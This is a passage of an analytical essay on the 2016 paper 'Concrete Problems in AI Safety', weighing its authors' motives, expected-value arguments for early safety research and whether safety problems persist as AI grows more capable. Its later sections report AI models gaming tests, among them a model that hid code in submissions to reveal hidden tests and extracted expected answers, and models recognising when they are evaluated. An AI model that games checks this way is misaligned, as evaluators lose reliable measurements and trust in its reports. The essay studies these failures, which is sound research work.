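Amodei gave the methodological motive more often than any other. In August 2016 he discussed the paper with Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in an interview for the Future of Life Institute (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). He said he found the work of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought-provoking. He did not deny that people might eventually face the extreme scenarios, and he was glad that someone was thinking about them. But he wanted to work on problems he could test, where a researcher predicts a fault, builds a system to look for it, finds that only part of the prediction was right, and tries again.

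Researchers cannot run tests on an AGI, because nobody can build one. Amodei told Wiblin that researchers who want to study something abstract or in the future usually look for a "short term bridge", meaning a similar problem that they can test now. His example was a computer game in which a boat is supposed to finish a race as fast as possible. The game also gives points for passing targets along the way, many of them in a small lagoon. The learning system discovered that it could collect the most points by circling in the lagoon and never finishing the race. Amodei concluded that designers can look at a reward, think they know what it means, and get completely different behaviour.

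By 2017 Amodei, Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind were also testing a possible remedy. Their system starts by acting at random and shows a person pairs of short video clips of its behaviour, and the person picks the better clip in each pair. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the system trains on its predictions instead of on a hand-written reward. The person keeps judging new clips, which improves the predictions. An Atari game took about ten million steps to learn, but usually needed only a few thousand human judgements. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip after a person had spent about half an hour choosing between clips. Amodei claimed only a little progress on one problem, but other researchers could measure it and try to improve on it.

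Steinhardt had made a similar case for starting with existing systems two years before *Concrete Problems*, in a conversation with Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. MIRI published a paraphrased summary (Steinhardt and Muehlhauser 2014). Steinhardt thought that people make better progress when they can turn one very hard problem into a series of problems of increasing difficulty. He wanted the series to run from the systems of the time to those of a few decades later, because he thought this would work better than guessing what AGI would look like.

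Steinhardt warned that work on the easier problems might be entirely different in kind from the work the harder ones required. Muehlhauser thought this would be common, because engineers could not simply test a self-improving AGI, switch it off, adjust it and test it again. Amodei accepted a similar risk in 2017, telling Wiblin that the final systems might be so different that his work would turn out to be ordinary machine learning with no special relevance to safety. He said he would be fairly content with that, since it would mean that nobody could have started on safety earlier.

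The methodological motive is the best documented, but it explains why the authors experimented on ordinary systems better than why they left out superintelligence. Leike and colleagues also experimented on existing algorithms, but said they had AGI in mind. Amodei and colleagues could have said the same without changing any of their experiments.

### A wary audience

Many AI researchers did not want to hear about superintelligence. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Conitzer (2016), an AI researcher at Duke University, described how they reacted to a talk Bostrom gave that year in Phoenix, at the field's main American conference. He saw several people complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. In a panel discussion after the talk, Oren Etzioni got supportive laughs for remarking that Bostrom had presented no data,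 although he admitted that the subject made this unavoidable. Dietterich asked what experiment could test the idea of an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi compared the talk to responding to the discovery of DNA's structure by only listing its possible abuses.

Conitzer traced the distrust to the AI winters, after which researchers had fought hard for scientific respect and learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. They also had good reason to distrust long forecasts, because most of them had dismissed the research that became deep learning, shortly before it produced the field's most impressive results.

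Conn met the same attitude at four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. According to Conn, researchers repeatedly insisted that the talks cover only short-term issues, and they "definitely didn't want to think about superintelligence". When they described their own research, they brought up control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought were also problems for advanced AI.

Conitzer and Conn show that the authors had an obvious strategic reason to avoid the subject, but not that they acted on it. The best evidence that they did is the conversation between Steinhardt and Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser said he had already drafted a case for safety research under the title "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Such a case would start from the growing use of autonomous software and the damage that badly engineered software can do. He also raised the possibility that MIRI could present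 itself in a way that was "less alien to the academic world", while still telling people which problems it considered most promising.

Steinhardt advised Muehlhauser that MIRI did not need to persuade anyone of its uncommon views about self-improving AGI to make the basic case for safety. He cited himself as someone who did not hold all those views but still thought the problem was really important. One of the first things he saw on MIRI's website was a claim he disagreed with, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal.

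Steinhardt's advice was strategic, but he also believed it. He thought that people had a terrible record of predicting the distant future, and that researchers did better by finding the next difficulty and working on it. Whether AI was 20, 50 or 100 years away made no difference to which problems he would work on. Muehlhauser strongly disagreed. He said that someone who expected AI to be more than 150 years away should perhaps leave AI safety and work on biosecurity. Steinhardt then conceded that a rough estimate of when AI would arrive should affect which field people choose, though not which problems they work on within it.

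Muehlhauser also saw a drawback to the milder presentation. He had learned from MIRI's workshops that researchers made far more useful progress when they asked how an AI would use a result. Those who treated the same subject as an interesting puzzle could work all day on something closely related and produce nothing that helped. Making the case sound less alien might therefore attract more researchers who would then work on the wrong things.

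Amodei came close to giving a strategic reason in 2017. He told Wiblin that machine learning researchers had been "a little bit confused" about AI safety, and that most of them thought it was about malevolent machines rising up against their creators. Even those who knew better worried that talking about safety would encourage such fears. Amodei considered this silly and wanted to show that researchers could make systems safer without preying on people's fears. He added that "we shouldn't go around with every other word we say being AGI". This sounds like advice about an audience, but at almost the same moment he gave the methodological reason, that researchers can't study a machine nobody can build.

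Two of Amodei's other remarks are weaker evidence than they look, because neither was about persuasion. In 2016, introducing a point about testing ideas by experiment, he told Baum that his difference with people worried about long-term risk was "more tactical". In 2017 he spoke of an "explicit strategy", by which he meant finding research problems that affect weak and powerful systems alike, working on them in weak systems, and updating the methods as the systems improve. Baum, who did not write the paper, was the one who praised it as a message that could "resonate across seemingly disparate audiences".

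### How far the evidence goes

*Concrete Problems* gives only the epistemic motive for leaving out the extreme scenarios, and Amodei's later remarks suggest that he meant it. The strategic motive probably contributed. Steinhardt had recommended this kind of framing in 2014, Amodei knew that his colleagues were suspicious of the subject, and he told Wiblin in 2017 about beliefs that would have alarmed some of them in 2016. But Steinhardt was one of six authors, and his 2014 advice was to MIRI about its own publicity. Amodei was looking back a year later, after being very pleased with the paper's reception. None of this shows that anyone cut a passage about superintelligence because it would put readers off.

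The framing also does not seem to be an attempt to disguise long-term research. Olah called the five problems "long-term research questions" in his post announcing the paper, and wrote that they were "minor issues today". That description would have done little to reassure a researcher who wanted nothing to do with the distant future. The authors' motives do not settle whether the paper left out premises that its case for safety research needed.

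Christiano, Schulman and Mané do not explain their reasons in any of these documents. Amodei told Baum that all the authors had found they shared a general perspective on the paper, but this is second-hand and does not distinguish between possible motives.

The silence about superintelligence is much less marked in most of the other agendas. Russell and colleagues discussed it openly, as did Dietterich and Horvitz. The Stanford group's 2030 horizon is enough to explain why it said so little about later developments, and there is no sign that it avoided superintelligence to please an audience.

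Unlike the other agendas, MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda started from smarter-than-human systems, even though Muehlhauser had already drafted the milder presentation in 2014. His worry about researchers who would work on the wrong things may explain this choice, but the 2014 conversation does not show that it does.

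## Does a small chance of advanced AI justify research now?

Authors who would not forecast advanced AI still had to explain why anyone should prepare for it. Russell and colleagues compared safety research to home insurance, arguing that a "non-negligible" chance of such AI is enough to justify a modest investment in the research.

### Rutherford, Woolley and the burning house

They cite two examples as evidence that scientists are too quick to call things impossible. Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", and in 1956 Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". Woolley's remark is the weaker example because, although a probe flew past Venus within seven years, no person has yet travelled to another planet.

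Russell and colleagues chose these predictions because they failed, so the examples don't show how often such predictions fail. Experts have also dismissed plenty of things that never happened, and many predictions about AI have been too optimistic, such as Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Rutherford's mistake therefore shows that an eminent expert's confidence is a poor reason for treating the chance of advanced AI as zero, but it isn't evidence that advanced AI is likely. If one in fifty confident dismissals by experts turned out to be wrong, someone who knew nothing about advanced AI except that an expert had confidently dismissed it should put the chance at about 2%.

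The comparison with home insurance is less convincing. A house fire is itself a loss, but Russell and colleagues discuss the probability that AI research will succeed, and that success might do no harm. Insurance also compensates the owner after a fire, whereas safety research is useful only if it makes the disaster less likely, so a smoke alarm would be a closer comparison.

It helps to write the argument as a condition. Research pays if

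$$p \times r \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of advanced AI, $r$ is the amount by which the research lowers the chance of disaster if such AI arrives, $L$ is the loss in a disaster, and $c$ is the cost of the research. The Rutherford example supports only a claim about $p$. But $r$ can never be larger than the chance of disaster without the research. Someone who thinks that advanced AI would almost certainly be harmless can accept any value of $p$ and still refuse to pay. To answer that person, Russell and colleagues have to rely on their other claims, such as the one that a capable system would avoid being switched off.

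### What a modest investment buys

Grants made in 2015 give an idea of the size of the "modest investment". *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced that Musk's gift would pay for a worldwide programme run by the Future of Life Institute. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute invited researchers to apply for $6 million of the gift and published a document on research priorities alongside the invitation. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported that the institute then chose 37 teams to share about $7 million, or about $190,000 per team, from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

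Nobody has measured $p$, $r$ or $L$, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that advanced AI has a 5% chance of arriving ($p = 0.05$), that the research would lower the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point ($r = 0.001$), and that a disaster would cost $1 trillion. Then

$$0.05 \times 0.001 \times \$1\ \text{trillion} = \$50\ \text{million}$$

which is five times Musk's gift, so the research pays. If $p$ is only 0.005, the product is $5 million and the research fails the test. The break-even chance is 1%.

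That gives "non-negligible" a definite meaning, but one that depends on the other numbers. If the research were ten times less effective, the break-even chance would be 10%, and many people who thought advanced AI was a real possibility would have no reason to fund the research.

The table shows the most that anyone could justify spending for different sizes of loss, with $r$ still at 0.001.

| Loss in a disaster | Limit if $p$ is 5% | Limit if $p$ is 0.5% |
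|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $5 million | $500,000 |
| $1 trillion | $50 million | $5 million |
| $100 trillion | $5 billion | $500 million |

The amount of spending that can be justified depends mainly on the size of the loss, which has by far the widest range. Raising the probability of advanced AI from 5% to certainty would multiply the justified spending by only twenty, whereas the loss could be anything from that of a bad day on the financial markets to the end of humanity. At $p = 0.05$, a loss of $200 billion is enough to justify Musk's gift. Justifying $5 billion requires a loss of $100 trillion, more than the world's annual output at the time. An author who takes no position on how bad an AI disaster could be can therefore defend a few million dollars in grants, but not a programme hundreds of times larger.

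The limits in the table are too generous for two reasons. The first few research teams will probably take the most promising problems, so a programme a hundred times larger won't lower the chance of disaster by a hundred times as much. The condition also compares research only with doing nothing, and the same money might do more good elsewhere.

### "More than 25 years"

Many sceptics thought $p$ was too small, or advanced AI too distant, to justify research now. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers' opinions. He responded with his own survey. In March 2016, AAAI sent a one-question anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, people it recognises for a long record of significant contributions to AI. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked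 the Fellows when they thought "we will achieve" it.

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. Eighty Fellows replied, or 41%.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, lead author on *Research Priorities*, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the experts whether AI was a threat. He had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that everyone who chose a later date was unworried. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" and was worried. They wrote that,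 by the same reasoning, people should ignore climate change.

Dafoe and Russell reported that Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers about the threat from human-level AI, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that it would be bad for humanity on balance, or catastrophic.

Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey could show, but they overreached when they suggested that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is "inevitable". The Fellows picked a time period and gave no probabilities, so someone who thought superintelligence merely more likely than not could have picked "more than 25 years".

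The answer "Never" is awkward for the insurance argument. Suppose the twenty Fellows who gave it were completely certain, so that $p$ is zero for each of them. The whole group would still average 1%, the break-even chance in the example, if the other sixty averaged only 1.3%. If all 113 Fellows who did not reply would also have said "Never", the sixty would need to average just over 3%. The survey gives no reason to think their estimates were lower than that.

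Etzioni's point about distance is stronger than his survey suggests, because delay can change the calculation. Economists usually count a future loss for less than a present one. If the $1 trillion disaster is 50 years away and they reduce its value by 3% a year, the $50 million in the example shrinks to about $11 million, slightly more than Musk's gift. At 5% a year it shrinks to about $4 million, less than the gift. People disagree about whether to discount deaths, but anyone who does, and who expects a moderate loss, needs at least a rough date. Russell and colleagues had asked only about success in the "foreseeable future". Since Russell expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, he must have thought that the foreseeable future was longer than Etzioni did, or that its exact length was unimportant.

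In a short response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He repeated that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, and said that his article had offered data nobody else had. That was true, but the data were about when AI Fellows expected superintelligence to arrive.

In *Communications of the ACM*, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) gave reasons for a low $p$. They wrote that most of deep learning's successes had come from training on large amounts of labelled data for narrow tasks such as recognising images. None of the algorithms improved themselves in the loop Good had imagined. This was a fair description of the field in early 2017. They concluded that the case for existential risk rested mostly on "mere logical possibility", and that the chance of a singularity was exceedingly small, at least in the foreseeable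 future.

Dubhashi and Lappin's evidence doesn't support so much confidence. They also observed that progress in AI comes in irregular and often unexpected spurts, which makes it hard to rule out a large one. They thought AI was still too immature for anyone to credibly assess the risk, unlike climate change or gene editing. If so, nobody could be sure that the risk was tiny.

A reader answered them in a letter to the magazine, arguing that computer science might be just one conceptual breakthrough away from general intelligence and that nobody knew whether it would come tomorrow or in ten years. Existing computing power, sensors and algorithms, the reader wrote, would then speed up further progress. The letter offered no evidence that one breakthrough would be enough. It is still a reasonable reply to someone who thinks the chance of advanced AI is almost zero, because that person needs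 grounds for believing that many breakthroughs are missing or that one of them is impossible.

### Could anyone do useful work so early?

Someone can accept that advanced AI is possible and still think that research in 2015 was too early to help. This objection concerns $r$ in the condition. A 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex gave the example that if Alan Turing had tried to solve computer security in 1945, he might have proposed locking the punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them.

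The web developer Maciej Cegłowski (2016) developed the objection in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk he gave in Zagreb that October. He compared the study of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. The alchemists were careful experimenters, but they lacked instruments precise enough to discover that the products of a reaction weigh as much as its ingredients. They were also fascinated by mercury because it is the only metal that is liquid at room temperature, and this led them badly astray. Cegłowski thought that people who study the mind have some good clues and some misleading ones, and can't yet tell which are which.

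MIRI (2017), in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, answered that people lose very little by starting research early if the dangers are easy to avert, but lose a great deal by starting late if the dangers are difficult but possible to avert. MIRI added that the risks from extremely capable systems look harder to address than those from existing AI and so probably need more time. This argument did not require confidence about dates, and MIRI said explicitly that it was not claiming that smarter-than-human AI was imminent.

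This is a good argument against waiting, but it leaves out the possibility that the problem is both difficult and impossible to work on until someone knows what the technology looks like. Early research would then achieve nothing, however much time it had. Cegłowski's alchemists were in that position, since another hundred years of thinking about mercury would not have given them chemistry.

The value of early research depends on how likely its results are to apply to the AI that people eventually build. In the example, suppose that a research programme would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point if its results applied. If there is a 10% chance that they will, $r$ is 0.001, as before, and the programme is worth $50 million. If there is only a 1% chance, the programme is worth $5 million, which is less than the $10 million Musk gave. The break-even figure is 2%. A sceptic therefore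 has to claim that early research will almost certainly be useless, rather than just probably useless, to defeat the insurance argument.

Cegłowski's own account of alchemy makes this hard. He credits the alchemists with modern experimental techniques, laboratory notebooks and the correct idea that matter consists of tiny particles, even though much of what they believed was wrong.

MIRI also suggested ways to improve the odds. It called the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem" and recommended that researchers try several approaches, prefer problems that would arise in many possible systems, and state ideas exactly enough for critics to refute them. One way to be that exact is to ask how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power. A researcher thinking about real computers can always say that some clever combination of algorithms will take care of a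 difficulty. With unlimited computing power, the proposal becomes simple enough to write on a whiteboard, where others can see its errors. This method catches bad reasoning, but it can't show whether the proposal applies to the machines that engineers will eventually build.

Cegłowski asked for too much on one point. He considered consciousness the most important clue to how minds work, and thought people understood it too poorly even to ask scientific questions about it. MIRI replied that engineers might build a machine that flexibly pursues its goals without understanding what makes people conscious. That seems right, since engineers had already built programs that beat the best human chess players without any theory of consciousness.

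Waiting for a clear warning works only if the warning comes early enough to finish the safety research. If the research takes twenty years and the warning comes ten years before advanced AI, people who waited for it will finish ten years late. The Rutherford example is more useful here than it was as evidence about probability, because Dafoe and Russell noted that detailed designs for reactors and nuclear weapons followed Szilard's idea within a few years.

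Early research might also take attention, as well as money, away from other problems. Cegłowski feared that talk of superintelligence distracted the people who ran the technology industry from the surveillance and social control that their products already made possible. MIRI thought that attention to one danger would probably draw attention to related ones. Neither had evidence, and the effect probably depends on what the research is about. Work that also makes existing systems safer is easier to defend, since it would be worth something even if $p$ were zero.

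### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The last objection is that if a large enough loss can always offset a small chance, people can use the same reasoning to justify almost anything.

Philosophers call the problem "Pascal's mugging". *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2022) retells a story that Bostrom published in 2009. A stranger in a dark alley tells the philosopher Blaise Pascal that he has magical powers, and offers him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal hardly believes him. But if there is even one chance in a quadrillion that he is telling the truth, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average, which is more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over. Almost everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, but people disagree about what it is.

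A contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) accused people who worried about AI of the same mistake. Those people argued that even if the chance of extinction was very low, it was surely wise to devote some brainpower to preventing it. The contributor thought many other risks were more pressing and more probable, and said that some of the argument's most vocal supporters had been the first to identify the fallacy.

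The journalist Dylan Matthews heard a more extreme version of this argument that year at a conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes the estimate behind it, Bostrom's calculation that the future could contain $10^{52}$ human lives of a hundred years each if people learned to travel between solar systems and to run copies of human brains on computers. People at the conference told Matthews that even a tiny reduction in the risk from AI would therefore save far more lives than fighting poverty. Matthews replied that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything", as quoted in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021).

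Arithmetic shows that he was right about this version. Suppose a charity can save a life for $5,000, so Musk's $10 million could have saved 2,000 people. With $10^{52}$ lives at stake, AI research saves more lives in expectation if it has more than about two chances in $10^{49}$ of preventing extinction. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the condition no longer rules anything out. Meeting it doesn't even show that the research is a good idea. If there is one chance in $10^{40}$ that safety research will cause the extinction it was meant to prevent, the expected loss is a trillion lives.

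The argument in *Research Priorities* differs from Pascal's mugging because it can work with ordinary numbers and does not justify the research at every probability. In the example, the research has a $0.05 \times 0.001$ chance of preventing a disaster, or one in 20,000. Engineers and doctors regularly deal with smaller chances. The loss of $1 trillion is large but finite, and the research fails the test if $p$ drops below 1%.

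In *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, Wiblin (2015) wrote that most people working on AI safety thought their own chance of affecting the outcome was more like the chance that one vote decides an election, or that one extra researcher brings forward a cure for malaria, than an infinitesimal one. If 37 teams shared the one chance in 20,000 equally, each would have about one chance in 740,000. People vote and do medical research at long odds, and nobody calls that a Pascal's mugging.

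But Wiblin was describing what these people believed, and they could have been wrong. The defence works only for someone who thinks that $p$ and $r$ are of ordinary size. Russell and colleagues said that the probability needed only to be "non-negligible" but gave no threshold, so an author who has to concede a lower $p$ can compensate by raising $L$. If $p$ falls from 5% to 0.005%, a loss of $1,000 trillion gives the same $50 million as before. An author who keeps doing this will eventually reach Bostrom's $10^{52}$ lives, where Matthews's objection applies in full.

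One remedy is to agree on a loss that a sceptic would accept before discussing the probabilities. Cegłowski, who called "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" the hallmark of AI alarmism, opened his talk with a case where he thought this kind of caution was reasonable. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and went ahead after finding a satisfactory margin of safety. The calculation cost almost nothing compared with the bomb. He also thought the physicists could trust the answer because they understood the relevant physics fairly well, whereas nobody understood advanced AI that well in 2016. He objected to a lack of proportion, saying it would have been absurd for the physicists to think only about the atmosphere and forget that they were building nuclear weapons.

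## Do the same safety problems arise at every level of capability?

The insurance argument depends on the probability of advanced AI, which nobody could measure. Amodei and colleagues gave another argument that doesn't depend on that probability. They expected their research to help against both short-term and long-term risks, so there was reason to do it whether AI stalled at its 2016 level or went far beyond human ability.

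They never set the argument out step by step, but it needs three premises:

1. The problems exist now.
2. They persist or get worse as AI systems improve.
3. Solutions that researchers find on weak systems also work on strong ones.

The first premise is enough for someone who cares only about existing products, but anyone who fears an existential catastrophe also needs the other two, because a problem can remain after the methods that once solved it stop working.

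Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with a robot that cleans an office:

- *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- *Reward hacking.* The robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check every decision.
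- *Safe exploration.* While trying out new ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift.* The robot learned its job on factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in the office.

A fairly stupid robot could do any of these things, and a very intelligent one could do most of them if its designers had given it the wrong objective. This makes the first two premises seem almost obvious, but it doesn't support the third.

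### Steinhardt's bridge

Amodei and colleagues wrote that informal essays by two of them inspired parts of their paper. One was Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), which he wrote as a doctoral student. Steinhardt asked whether AI deserves as much care as engineers give to a bridge, and then whether it deserves more.

His answer to the first question was yes, and he thought machine learning did not meet even that ordinary standard. A trained model might contain hundreds of thousands of numbers that nobody could interpret, and a change to one part could alter everything else. He cited a program that identified names in text with 92% accuracy on one dataset and 58% on a similar-looking one. He doubted that machine learning researchers would dispute any of this.

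He also gave a tentative yes to the second question, for AI that could outperform people in all or almost all domains. He did not expect such AI soon, but he gave four reasons why people might find it unusually hard to control:

- An AI that acts in pursuit of a goal has far more possible behaviours than a bridge, so its designers may fail to predict what it will do.
- Its capabilities may change so fast that engineers cannot proceed by trial and error.
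- A bridge has a few jobs, mainly not falling down, and engineers know which properties matter for them. An AI would have a great many jobs, and nobody has a short list of properties that would make it safe.
- Facts are easier to learn than values. A system with a false belief will make wrong predictions and may notice, but the world might never "tell" a system that it has the wrong goal.

Steinhardt thought researchers could start working on these difficulties immediately. He suggested five directions, including methods for learning values and for making a system's reasoning transparent, and expected many of them to improve existing systems too.

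This is a more careful position than the argument from continuity. Steinhardt wrote that highly capable AI could pose risks that ordinary engineering does not address, so some of the difficulty is missing from weak systems. His fourth reason applies at every level of capability. A cleaning robot may know exactly how to disable its vision, and it will not learn from anything in the office that doing so was wrong. His second reason applies only when capability grows quickly. Researchers can use a cleaning robot to study wrong goals, but not to learn how to manage without trial and error.

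### Uber, Netflix and Watson

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real cases, all from before 2020.

They chose two fatal car crashes as examples for safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the company was collecting data for its driving software. The software had not identified her as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk, and the operator who was supposed to take over had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards how their operators behaved, but rarely did. The US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

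The other crash happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but did nothing. Investigators listed overreliance on automation among the causes.

Raji and Dobbe used the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, as their example of side effects. A class action accused Netflix of exposing customers' private viewing records through the contest. Raji and Dobbe doubted that the company would have given up the gain in accuracy without a law protecting those records.

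Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years trying to turn it into an adviser on treatment. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patients' records, so its advice came from official guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 regulators approved a new drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients. Only four of them had lung cancer, which was too few to change Watson's recommendations, but doctors revised the guidelines for lung cancer.

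Raji and Dobbe concluded that the vocabulary of 2016 covers a range of real failures but overemphasizes the designer's control of the system. In both car crashes, a safety measure existed but people did not use it properly.

Their cases give the first premise some support, but the fit is loose. Amodei and colleagues had in mind an agent that tries unfamiliar actions in order to learn from them, whereas the Uber car was driving badly while its owner gathered data. Netflix staff released the viewing records on purpose. Raji and Dobbe also picked cases to match the definitions, so their paper doesn't show how common such failures are.

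The cases are stronger evidence against an unstated assumption behind the first premise, that technical research on these problems will prevent much of the harm that existing AI does. A better exploration algorithm would not have made Uber's managers check on their operators. Someone concerned only with road deaths might do more good by changing how companies supervise their tests than by doing this research.

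Reward hacking is a much clearer example of a problem that already existed. Amodei and colleagues cited a genetic algorithm that was supposed to design a circuit to keep time but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. No manager or distracted operator contributed to that failure. Examples like this one and the racing boat that circled in a lagoon make the first premise the best supported of the three.

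### Do stronger models cheat more?

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that in the "relatively simple systems" of 2016, reward hacking might not occur, or might do little harm before engineers fixed it. They expected this to change for two main reasons. A more complex agent has more possible strategies, so one of them is more likely to exploit a flaw in the reward. And a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop doing so when a system optimizes it strongly. For example, a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it does more cleaning, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

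The Future of Life Institute's 2016 podcast *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* introduced its subject as issues AI might raise over the next five to ten years. Those ten years have passed, so researchers can now check whether AI raised those issues.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to find the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

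The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would later run. On another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such runs:

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
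|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. Discarding the runs did not help much because it left several of the longest tasks with no data.

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. This fits the prediction that reward hacking gets worse, but the finding covers only one model on one set of tasks. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR said it changed no conclusions as a result.

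Studies that compare many models are less alarming. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between a coding agent's score on tests it can see and its score on hidden tests of the same program. Strong and weak models both came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so their gaps were smaller. No model closed the gap completely. Some of this difference is probably due to competence, since a weak model can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because it does not know how to write a better program. The gap is therefore an imperfect measure of hacking.

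*EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking fell as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable. But OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more often on ambiguous problems. The study also could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks as the older ones became easy to solve honestly, which would look like an improvement on a fixed set of problems.

Training seems to explain more of the variation in reward hacking than capability does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports high rates in models whose later training consisted mostly of reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o3. Rates were close to zero in models such as GPT-4o and the Claude 4.5 series, for which reinforcement learning was one part of broader training that also covered safety. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases on a benchmark of this kind, while R1-Zero,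 a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Two models from one family can't establish a general rule, and *EvalSafetyGap* draws no conclusion about the overall effect of scale because different studies measured the rates in different ways.

The ability to hack a reward seems to grow with a model's capability, at least past some threshold, while the inclination to do so depends on how developers train the model. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports evidence on both. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) hacked at a rate of only 0.08 and scored only 0.10 on a probe of how well it could work out what a flawed test would accept. Models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on the same probe, and between 0.68 and 0.82 after developers had tuned them to follow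 instructions. But safety training could partly stop the tuned models from using what they had worked out.

Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, and possibly more severe as agents worked for longer. This is a narrower prediction than that stronger models cheat more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* partly supports it. Models hacked little on tasks with one or two steps and more on longer ones, with a sharp rise at five steps and no further increase after that. The fifth step was also the first scored against criteria hidden from the model, which may explain the rise better than task length does.

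*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also predicted that an agent that had found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested a very similar claim by having models play a series of games with memory of the earlier ones. Three of the five models hacked, often after several games of ordinary play, and once a model had hacked, it almost certainly hacked again. The other two never hacked in this set-up, so the prediction holds only for agents that find the flaw and use it.

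Overall, the evidence that these problems persist as systems become more capable is much stronger than the evidence that they worsen. But even a falling failure rate can mean more failures if people give the systems more work. A model that cheats on 2% of 1,000 tasks cheats 20 times, while a successor that cheats on 1% of 10,000 tasks cheats 100 times. Whether any of these failures would be catastrophic depends on other factors, such as how much power the system has.

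### A problem missing from the list

The argument from continuity also relies on the assumption that the problems researchers can find in weak systems are the ones that will matter in strong ones. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, fits this assumption poorly because the weakest models barely have it.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined how well open models can tell tests from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Models with two billion parameters or fewer did little better than guessing. The best model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.714, while people had scored 0.819 in an earlier study by Needham and colleagues.

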